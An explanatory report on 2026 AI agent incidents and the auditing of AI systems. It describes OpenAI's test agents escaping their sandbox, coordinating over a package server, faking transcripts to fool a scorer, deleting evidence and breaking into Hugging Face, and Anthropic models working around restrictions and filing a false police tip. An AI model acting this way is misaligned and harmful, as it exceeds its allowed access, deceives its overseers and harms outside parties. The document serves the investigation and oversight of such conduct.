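In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave agents a set of tasks called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server for software packages, and then found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

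Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, it blamed an autonomous AI agent system but did not identify the model. A detailed technical timeline followed on 27 July, according to the security company HiddenLayer (2026). OpenAI gave a talk about the incident at the Black Hat security conference in early August, and Willison (2026) condensed the talk into a list of dates in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Later that month, OpenAI published a technical report.

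On 26 August, METR, an outside organisation that studies the risks of AI models, published its own review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI and METR both relied on the transcripts of OpenAI's agents and on messages from OpenAI's server, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate records. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't set out to check its claims. Hugging Face's server records are a separate source, but the agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems, so an investigator should ask whether the agents could reach the logs.

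Records also survived at companies outside the dispute. HiddenLayer's monitoring had captured two public repositories that the agents used during the attack, along with their change histories. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described scripts that the agents had left in public web links. The same month, Reuters reported that the researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller had found signs of agents probing Hugging Face in May.

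| Event in 2026 | Who recorded it | When somebody noticed | What the accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May: an agent uses an exposed access token to search Hugging Face for a file | OpenAI | By August, when OpenAI published it | METR, whose review starts later, and Willison |
| 13 May: agents reportedly take over two accounts and send malformed files | Traces found by Wiedermann-Moeller | September | OpenAI, in its description of that day |
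| 26 May: agents create a repository on Hugging Face with exposed tokens | OpenAI | An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access at about that time | METR and Willison |
| 27 June: a security tool raises an alert about the test | OpenAI | The same day, but staff let the test continue | Willison |
| 4–5 July: the agents' activity causes an outage | OpenAI | 5 July | Willison has the deleted messages but not the saved storage |
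| 11–13 July: the break-in | Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside services | Hugging Face within days, OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face did not identify the model in its first notice |
| July: agents store scripts in chains of shortened links | A link-shortening service | September | Hugging Face knew of the scripts but not this list of links |
| 19 July: agents regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server | OpenAI | 19 July | METR, whose review ends on 13 July |

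Willison was summarising a talk, so some of the omissions in his timeline may come from OpenAI's presentation and others from his own selection.

The date in the third column sometimes shows only when somebody saw a sign of trouble. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the ExploitGym test and worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. More than a week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incidents still didn't know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. The company had a good record of the problem before the break-in, but its staff didn't respond to it properly.

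### How OpenAI learned of its role

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face twice that month. On 17 July, after reading about the breach, it asked as a customer whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. (Willison lists this under 16 July, the day of the disclosure.) Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems, but the alert at first seemed unrelated to the breach.

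On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files saved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in.

Willison describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that it was responsible. OpenAI's report confirms the story but concludes only that the match made it possible the two companies were investigating the same incident. This caution seems right, because agents had collected some of their credentials from public web pages, where a different attacker could also have found them. The connection became much stronger when Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

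Neither company could have made this identification as quickly from its own records. OpenAI had transcripts and stolen credentials but had not yet connected them with the breach, while Hugging Face had evidence of an intruder it couldn't identify. The description of the exchange comes from OpenAI, but it embarrasses the company, which makes it easier to believe.

### Whether the deleted messages survived

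According to Willison, OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the outage of 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that the company had cleared the message board and repaired the flaw by 6 July. Clearing the board made sense because any agent that found it could use what earlier agents had written. But the messages were also evidence of how the agents had learned to cooperate.

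OpenAI's technical report adds that on 5 July the company took the server offline and preserved its storage. The messages survived if staff saved the storage before they cleared the board and the saved part included the agents' notes. The dates are consistent with staff saving the storage first, but they don't prove it.

The report also quotes a message from 12 May in which an agent asked others to upload a missing file. Its text must have survived in either the saved storage or a transcript. An agent's transcript normally contains the messages it wrote and read, so transcripts from May and June could supply many of the deleted messages.

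OpenAI probably still has most of the early messages, but this conclusion depends on its own statement about the storage saved on 5 July. METR's review can't confirm it, because METR read OpenAI's 20 July copy of a new board, which agents built on 8 July after OpenAI had closed the first. To settle the question, somebody independent would have to open the saved storage and compare its messages with the earlier transcripts.

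### What METR could check

METR's review at OpenAI is a useful example of the procedure under pressure. Its team spent six days there and worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

For the team's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample can't show how common the behaviour was, because it leaves out agents that used the board but stayed away from Hugging Face. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the board's location, which made them a much better basis for counting. Some of these were already in the first set.

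The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated when the actions happened and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. The estimates are good enough to trace the attack hour by hour, but using them to decide which of two agents acted first within the same minute would be risky.

To measure how complete their dataset was, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the dataset had written well over 95% of the messages, but many transcripts had missing pieces, so the dataset contained only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, a figure near 90% could be off by about six percentage points either way. The test also doesn't cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere,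 such as through files on outside services.

Some of the agents had altered their transcripts, which they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, and these were small and obvious. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR says it can't rule out more careful forgeries, which would have been harder to find.

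The board is open to a similar doubt, because OpenAI copied it the day after agents gained administrator access to the machines that held it. METR saw no sign that agents had successfully edited or deleted messages, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check. If an outside witness had held a checkpoint of the board from 13 July, METR could have tested directly whether the older messages had later been changed.

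METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. The analysis agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for one chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the analysis agents had lied. No team could have read so much text in six days without help, but having another company's model reread a sample would have been an easy safeguard.

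OpenAI set the period for the review and could remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also disclosed that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of its editorial decisions. METR's statement that OpenAI removed nothing important is reassuring, but readers can't verify it themselves.

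METR's review concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. HiddenLayer, writing before the review, described the goal as getting the solution to the test, and OpenAI's report also describes agents looking for solutions online. METR's conclusion about motive is the review's most valuable finding, and no outside record could have supplied it, since Hugging Face's servers could record which files the agents took but not why. The agents' written reasoning can be unfaithful, as the hint experiments showed, but here it is the best available evidence of motive.

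### What outsiders added in September

Several outlets published the news about May, but their reports all trace back to Wiedermann-Moeller's evidence. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) and Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) are the same Reuters story, and 李's *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face* summarises it in Chinese.

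According to 李, Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had broken into two Hugging Face user accounts on 13 May and used them to send malformed files to the company's servers. He thought this looked like an attempt to map the network. Two outside experts reviewed the findings. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the activity fitted what people already knew about the agents, and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

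OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had already disclosed the events of 13 May and had told Hugging Face about them privately. The August report does cover that date, and describes an agent that needed a missing protein database file, searched Hugging Face for it, and used somebody's exposed access token. But its account of that day mentions one token and no malformed files, so the September finding mostly changes the known extent of the activity.

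The evidence for each part differs:

- OpenAI has admitted that one of its agents used a Hugging Face token on 13 May. The company had little reason to invent this, and the admission is strong evidence.
- The malformed files rest on one researcher's traces and two experts' judgement that they fit a pattern. Hugging Face's logs for the two accounts, matched with OpenAI's transcripts from that day, could settle the matter.
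- Nobody has shown that the May activity led to the July break-in. Reuters reported no evidence that the probing got into Hugging Face's systems.

Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI might have prevented the later attack if it had noticed the probing in May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Swarm traces began when three people at a start-up called Parse learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking for traces of this activity, they found a chain of shortened web links, each containing a piece of code and the address of the next link. They and their colleagues scanned millions of links and reassembled more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads, which had been publicly available for over two months.

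Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face ran the link-shortening service, so its links could be used to check both companies' accounts. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched material from its investigation, although it hadn't known about this collection of links. The match suggests that Hugging Face's evidence was fairly complete, at least for this part of the attack. However, a stored script shows what an agent prepared but doesn't prove that the script ran.

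Swarm traces also reports that agents tried to delete evidence of their work, while OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. Both could be right, because an agent might delete a file to fool a scorer, to tidy up or to avoid discovery, and the public links don't show which. OpenAI's August report had already described agents chaining outside web services together, so Swarm traces goes too far in saying that nobody had disclosed any of its details before.

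Companies may have good reason to revise their public descriptions of an incident as new records turn up. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI updated its description over the summer, for instance to add limited use of four accounts on outside services. It argues that such corrections are useful if they are dated, because readers can then see what a company knew and when.

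### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic's incidents that year came to light mainly through its own transcripts. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had by then reviewed more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The search eventually covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. It later published one of the transcripts for others to study, which very few developers do.

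A search finds only the kind of event it is designed to detect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that checked recent evaluations for models escaping their test environment or exploiting mistakes in its setup. These monitors could miss a model that fills in a form on a public website, because it may do neither.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

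In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic presumably had the transcript from the day of the run, so the delay probably came from the time it took to find the tip among everything else its models had done.

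The police website's records could add to Anthropic's account by showing when the tip arrived, what text the site received, and whether an officer read it or passed it to a detective before it was classed as spam. If the site logs senders' addresses, the police could also look for other submissions that Anthropic's search missed. But a tip line that promises anonymity may deliberately keep no addresses. Only Anthropic could then connect the tip with its model, because the text alone wouldn't show that an AI model wrote it.

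The same applies to the other websites in the review. "Minimal impact" is a claim about what happened on other people's systems, but Anthropic's transcripts contain only what the model sent and what came back. They couldn't show, for example, whether an employee had spent a morning following up a false report. A developer that finds such an action should immediately give the site the exact time and text, even if its own analysis is unfinished, because the site may delete its logs within weeks.

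Investigators found the agents' messages and motives in OpenAI's transcripts, but they needed Hugging Face's records to connect the agents with the break-in, and traces on public websites to test how far the agents' activity had gone. The evidence for the dates and extent of the actions in Anthropic's October review still comes largely from the company's search of its own transcripts.

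## Auditing AI systems and grading the evidence

An auditor who has only a company's own transcripts can still give an opinion, but readers need to know how far it depends on the company. Professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an audit of an AI agent can depend on the audited party in two other ways. The auditor may use an AI system built on the same model as the agent, which probably has the same blind spots, and the evidence may be logs that the audited party could have changed.

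### Three grades for one audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. One, the *principal* grade, depends on who controls the auditor. Another, the *substrate* grade, depends on how much technology the auditor's AI system shares with the audited one, including the model, tools and safeguards.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting |
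| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and set of tools, with at most a shared cloud |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI model, and a separate route to the data |

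The *evidence* grade depends on who could have altered the records without the auditor finding out.

| Grade | Evidence | Tampering the auditor could detect | Tampering that would go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None | Any |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the agent | Changes by the operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records, with fingerprints of the log held by outside witnesses | Later changes by any of these parties | Records that the provider fabricated before sealing them |
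| 3 | Records from attested software, or outputs with a proof of which model produced them | Fabrication before sealing, as well as later changes | Tampering by someone who has broken the attestation hardware |

If an opinion rests on several records, the weakest one sets the evidence grade. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit by a regulator's own auditor would therefore get 0 overall if it checked an agent using the agent's own model and self-reported logs.

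If either side won't disclose which technology it uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. The disclosure has to cover what was running at the time, because a safeguard can load only some of its rules and give no warning. A named person, never an AI system, has to sign the opinion.

On these scales, METR's review of the Hugging Face incident would get a principal grade of about 2, though the fit isn't exact because OpenAI didn't pay METR. The substrate grade would be 0 or 1 wherever METR's staff didn't repeat the check, because METR relied on one of OpenAI's models to read much of the material. OpenAI's transcripts would normally get 1 for evidence, but those that agents had partly faked deserve 0. The review would get 0 or 1 overall. These grades show where somebody could have misled METR, not that its findings are wrong.

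Existing rules mostly cover the first scale. The EU AI Act lets providers assess some high-risk systems themselves and requires an outside body to assess others, but it has no rule about whether the assessor uses the same model. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and its definition of independence also concerns only who the auditor is.

### How many opinions nine AI judges give

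Using more AI reviewers makes up for a shared blind spot less than an auditor might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding by Kohli that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

A formula from survey sampling converts this into a correlation. If *n* judges have the same correlation *ρ* between each pair, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent judges:

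*n*effective = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With nine judges and two effective votes, 2 = 9 / (1 + 8*ρ*), so 1 + 8*ρ* = 4.5 and the correlation *ρ* is about 0.44. At this correlation, a hundred judges would give only about 2.26 effective votes, and no number of judges could give more than 2.29.

Kohli's judges scored AI-generated text and did not audit agents, so the correlation could be different in an audit. The formula also describes the reliability of an average, but an auditor may need only one reviewer to flag a problem. The correlation between pairs isn't enough information for that purpose.

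Toeda repeated the paper's calculations and showed that measurements on pairs of reviewers fit two models equally well, although the models make different predictions for larger panels. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation between reviewers is 0.44, both models predict that two reviewers together miss 4.94% of faults. In the paper's model, all reviewers that share the weak component miss certain faults, so nine reviewers still miss 4.64%. In the other model, faults vary in difficulty, and nine reviewers miss only 0.94%. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the point and propose tests with panels of at least three reviewers, the smallest size at which the predictions differ.

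### Why an internal audit could find so little

The paper's main example is an invented agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags anything that doesn't match. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider four faults that it could miss:

- A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent ignore a mismatch.
- Somebody submits a duplicate invoice with altered payment details.
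- An operator rewrites the agent's log of flagged items.
- The agent secretly cooperates with an AI auditor to suppress a finding.

The company's internal audit team then checks the work with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. This audit's grades are 1, 0 and 1, so it gets 0 overall, even though many firms would consider it serious.

To estimate what the audit would find, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses come from blind spots the two agents share, and that the team reports 60% of what its agent finds. Under these assumptions, the first agent misses 100 of 1,000 hidden instructions in suppliers' notes. The second agent also misses the 90 that fall in shared blind spots. It has about a 1% chance of missing each of the other ten, so it catches about 9.9 of them. The team reports 60% of those, or about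 5.9 of the 100 that the first agent missed.

The audit therefore finds 5.9% of the hidden instructions that the first agent missed. The calculation for duplicate invoices is the same. The audit finds none of the rewritten logs or secret cooperation because, under the model's assumptions, only tamper-evident records would reveal them.

All of these figures follow from numbers the researchers chose rather than measured on a real agent. If the shared portion of the misses is anywhere from 80% to 95% and the team reports 40% to 80% of findings, the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The two zeros don't depend on those numbers, but they do depend on the assumption about tamper-evident records, since an operator who rewrote a log carelessly might well get caught even without such records.

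The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors find on their own. An experienced auditor who phoned a few suppliers might discover the duplicate invoices without the second agent's help. The example is a good argument against relying on a related model to do the checking, but it doesn't measure how well internal audit teams perform. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known faults in working agents and count how many each kind of audit catches. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose this as the next step.

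### A valid record of part of a page

A high evidence grade means tampering would be hard to hide, but the record may still cover only part of what it appears to cover. Ghanem and Al-Bander take their example from Hillier, whose company Certisyn keeps fingerprints of public web pages so that people can check later whether a page has changed. Certisyn's software stopped reading a page after 8,388,608 bytes, so the fingerprint of a longer page covered only the beginning.

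Somebody could rewrite the end of the page without changing such a fingerprint. Yet the fingerprint is correct, and it would deserve the top evidence grade if the company signed it, lodged it with a witness and produced it on attested hardware.

Certisyn's register held 3,413 addresses, and the company had to exclude 82 because it might have read them only in part. For 74 of these, the reading was exactly the maximum length allowed. The other eight were compressed pages that had also been cut off at that length but became longer when the software unpacked them.

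Hillier's data also shows that length is a poor check on content. Of 298 pages whose fingerprint changed between readings, 294 kept the same number of bytes, so a check that compared only length would have missed them.

An agent's log can have the same problem. If a harness saves only the first 10,000 characters of each tool's output, an error message after that point is missing from a log that is otherwise accurate and sealed. The missing text wouldn't leave a gap in the entry numbers, because the tool call still has an entry.

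Ghanem and Al-Bander require every record that an opinion relies on to state three things: whether the reading finished, which set of things the record comes from, and what the record-keeper excluded and why. If a record lacks these statements, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that somebody observed. The audit report gives the percentage of records that include these statements, separately from the three grades.

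This is a useful addition, though it relies on the record-keeper to describe the limits honestly. Zhao's method requires stronger evidence, a second record that would show an action missing from the first. The two approaches work well together because the second record can also be incomplete.

### Whether the lowest grade should decide

The argument for using the lowest grade is that someone who wants an undeserved good opinion needs to exploit only one weakness. An auditor under the company's control may sign anything, and an independent auditor given falsified logs may reach the wrong conclusion in good faith. Averaging the grades would hide such a weakness, since two excellent grades could make up for a zero.

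Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on their own model, where it performed worse than this argument suggests. The table lists each audit's grades in the order principal, substrate, evidence. The last column gives the percentage of missed faults that the audit would surface and report, for whichever of the four faults it handles worst.

| Audit | Grades | Lowest | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
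| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, different technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% |

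Two audits with an overall grade of 1 score 0% and 51.6%, so audits with the same grade can differ widely. The higher-scoring audit exceeds the score of the proposed minimum for high-risk systems, but it still doesn't meet that minimum because its auditors work for the company.

That reversal depends on a generous assumption about the top substrate grade, which requires both a mix of AI models from different vendors and ordinary software that applies fixed rules. If the fixed rules help only with the faults they were written for, the internal team's score falls to 30.6%, below the high-risk minimum's 45.8%. A firm therefore can't use the model to decide which of these two audits to buy.

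A deeper objection is that the three scales have no common unit, so a 2 for control of the auditor need not equal a 2 for evidence. Splitting one level of the evidence scale in two would change the overall grade of some audits, even though nothing about those audits had changed.

The researchers also compared the lowest-grade rule with averaging and multiplying the three grades, across all 64 possible combinations. Averaging made an audit look better than its worst case justified in 92.2% of combinations, compared with 26.6% for the lowest grade and 15.6% for multiplication. However, multiplication undervalued audits in 34.4% of combinations, compared with 23.4% for the lowest grade. All three methods ranked audits by their worst case about equally well. These results are a strong argument against averaging, but the lowest grade is preferable to multiplication mainly because it is easy to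 read.

The proposed minimum has another weakness, which is that the four faults don't include a provider fabricating a record before sealing it. If that counts as a threat, every audit below the top evidence grade scores zero in its worst case, including one that meets the high-risk minimum.

Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that auditors should always publish all three grades, and they treat the minimums as placeholders. Readers probably lose little by ignoring the overall grade, since three numbers are easy to read and the lowest is obvious.

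A company can also grade itself too generously. Hillier gave Certisyn's own records a 2 for both control and evidence, and acknowledged that a grade a company gives itself is a claim by an interested party.

### Outside assessments of AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced models have begun to let outsiders examine how they use those models internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small *rogue deployments*, in which agents keep running without permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

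Outside reviewers sometimes see little beyond the company's own account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report under review. Anthropic could remove any part of the review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers in this position can find weak arguments in a company's report but are unlikely to find an incident that the report leaves out. If Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale applied to companies' reports as well as agents' accounts, the evidence for this review would score 0.

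Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The company argues that it can't make all the relevant information public, because some of it could help malicious users or competitors, but that independent evaluators can examine that information and publish reasoned conclusions.

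Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached readers without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic had removed it. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose the removal and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

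The main benefit of giving an auditor more access is that the auditor can choose what to look at, which makes it harder for the company to leave something out unnoticed. More access doesn't mean that the public can check more. It also doesn't raise the evidence grade, because an auditor with an employee's access may still be reading files that the company could have edited.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Companies don't make standard safety claims that somebody could cleanly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can apply agreed rules to confidential books, but an assessor without agreed rules has to rely on judgement, which outsiders can't examine if the evidence is secret.

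METR's assessment supports this concern. Much of the material that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. If Anthropic won't publish the evidence, it could at least let a second team examine it separately. If the two teams reached different conclusions, readers would see how much depended on interpretation. Anthropic is already working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, but this helps in this way only if more than one evaluator examines the same question.

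### Testing whether a developer's record understates the risk

A developer may report few incidents because its agents behave well or because its monitoring misses incidents. To find out which, an outsider can try to get past the monitoring. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic and found several new weaknesses. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system and also found new weaknesses.

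These tests show that a clean monitoring record is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks. The tests didn't measure how often real agents have exploited the weaknesses, and someone would have to search past transcripts to find out. METR has argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

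An assessor can also make the company commit to specific statements. At the start of a 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist of assumptions the assessment would depend on. The answers are still the company's own account, but they fix what it claimed, much as Zhao's method fixes a claim before an audit. METR couldn't publish the answers at the time, so outsiders couldn't compare them with later events.

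Testing only the finished model may not be enough. Cotra points out that it's hard to tell whether a good score on a safety test reflects safe behaviour or training to do well on such tests. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* proposes that outsiders also examine earlier versions of the model, records of its behaviour during training, the reward signals it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. If a model behaved deceptively halfway through training and then stopped, these records could help them judge whether the developer fixed the cause or only taught the model to hide the deception.

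*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* to describe how much confidence an audit of a developer can give. Level 1 is the baseline and Level 2 is the near-term goal. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, and Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. At higher levels, auditors get more access and make more comprehensive assessments (*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*).

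The levels and the three grades measure different things, so an audit report could include both. An auditor might see nearly everything a developer has and still analyse it with the developer's own model. A reader told only that the auditor had extensive access would have no reason to suspect a shared blind spot.

### Ordinary logs in capability tests

People who test an agent on a benchmark usually control the harness, so an unsigned log is usually good enough. But most benchmarks report only whether the agent passed each task.

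A pass can mislead because the agent may have found a shortcut, such as stealing the answers, which was one aim of the attack on Hugging Face. An agent can also complete a task correctly but do something dangerous on the way. A failure can mislead too, if the harness prevented the agent from doing something it could otherwise do.

The airline part of tau-Bench, which tests customer service agents, includes a measure called pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task five times in a row. Log analysis showed that the test had under-elicited performance on this measure by nearly 50%, so the agents could do considerably better than their scores suggested. The logs also showed ways the agents would fail in real use that were not apparent from the scores.

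A measure like this magnifies small problems. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 59% chance of five successes in a row. If a fault in the harness lowers the success rate to 80%, that chance falls to 33%. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the agent had become much less reliable, but the log could show that the harness caused the drop.

When a developer runs a benchmark on its own system and publishes only the score, an auditor should ask for the logs of both the passes and the failures. The developer has an interest in what the logs contain, so the auditor should also rerun some of the tasks on a harness the developer doesn't control.

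## Assigning responsibility from the records

An audit can show that an agent broke a rule without showing who should answer for it. People who ask who was responsible may want to know which component caused the outcome, who authorized the action, or who is legally liable. Good logs can often show the cause, but they can show authorization only if somebody recorded the permission in enough detail. Liability also depends on contracts and statutes, so a court may find it hard to decide even with complete logs.

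Suppose Priya, who works in accounts at a building firm, asks the firm's finance agent to pay a supplier €40,000. The agent passes the job to a *sub-agent*, another agent that handles payments. The sub-agent looks up the supplier's account number with an outside company's tool and sends a payment order to the bank. The supplier's account number ends in 17, but the money goes to a stranger's account ending in 52. Working out which step went wrong requires a separate record of each handover.

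| Handover | Useful record | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Priya to agent | A grant naming the payee, amount and account | Whether anyone approved this payment |
| Agent to sub-agent | The instruction, with the identity of both agents | Whether the agent gave a wrong instruction or the sub-agent departed from a right one |
| Sub-agent to lookup tool, and back | The request and the reply | Whether the tool returned the wrong number or something changed it later |
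| Sub-agent to bank | The order as the bank received it | Whether the wrong number came from the firm or the bank |

### The payment with and without an independent record

The firm's harness log shows that the lookup tool returned 52, while the tool vendor's log shows that it returned 17. Each company could have edited its own log and has a reason to blame the other. The bank's record shows that the order contained 52 when it arrived, but not where the number changed. These records are not enough to determine the cause. If the firm sues the vendor, it will probably lose, because a claimant normally has to prove its case.

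Suppose a third company runs a gateway between the sub-agent and the tool, and the gateway saved the tool's reply. If the saved reply contains 52, the error came from the tool. If it contains 17, the number changed inside the firm's system, and the model provider's copy of the traffic may show where. For example, that copy might show that the harness gave the model 17 and the model wrote 52 in the payment order. This would be strong evidence, because the provider has no reason to invent a mistake by its own model.

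The gateway doesn't show what Priya approved. If her grant names the supplier and the amount but no account, it is unclear whether anyone authorized a payment to account 52. The firm probably still owes the supplier €40,000 whichever component caused the mistake, and its contract with the model provider may limit how much the firm can recover.

### How much of the chain a log preserves

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

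- *Action recoverability*: the record contains the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- *Lifecycle coverage*: it also contains the steps around them, such as retries, approvals and handovers.
- *Policy checkability*: it has the fields an auditor needs to decide whether the agent followed a given rule.
- *Responsibility attribution*: it connects each action with everyone in the chain behind it.
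- *Evidence integrity*: the record has protection against unnoticed changes.

A record can fail any one of these while meeting the others. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that appears in none of the relevant entries, nobody can check the rule from the log, however many events it contains.

Two proposed measures of responsibility attribution use the chain from the component that carried out an action back to the person who started it. For each action, they count how far an auditor can follow this chain without a gap. *Attribution completeness* (AC) is the share of relevant actions with a fully recovered chain, and *attribution chain depth* (ACD) is the average length recovered.

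Suppose the firm makes ten payments, each with a chain of four: the payment tool, the sub-agent, the agent and the user. The log preserves the whole chain for six payments, but only the tool and the sub-agent for the other four. Then:

AC = 6 / 10 = 0.6

ACD = (6 × 4 + 4 × 2) / 10 = 3.2

Despite the average of 3.2 out of 4, nobody can tell from the log who ordered four of the payments. Both measures require the true chain for comparison, so they are easier to use in a test than in a real investigation. Even a perfect score shows only who called whom. In Priya's case, the chain would be the same whether the tool or the model had introduced the wrong number.

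Aegis, Nian and colleagues' own recording tool, checks each tool call's arguments against the operator's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In the test of 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model's reply typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

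Aegis captures the component that made the call much better than the chain behind it, and the chain matters most for responsibility. The evidence also comes from the researchers' own tools, and they haven't fully audited any deployed system.

### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

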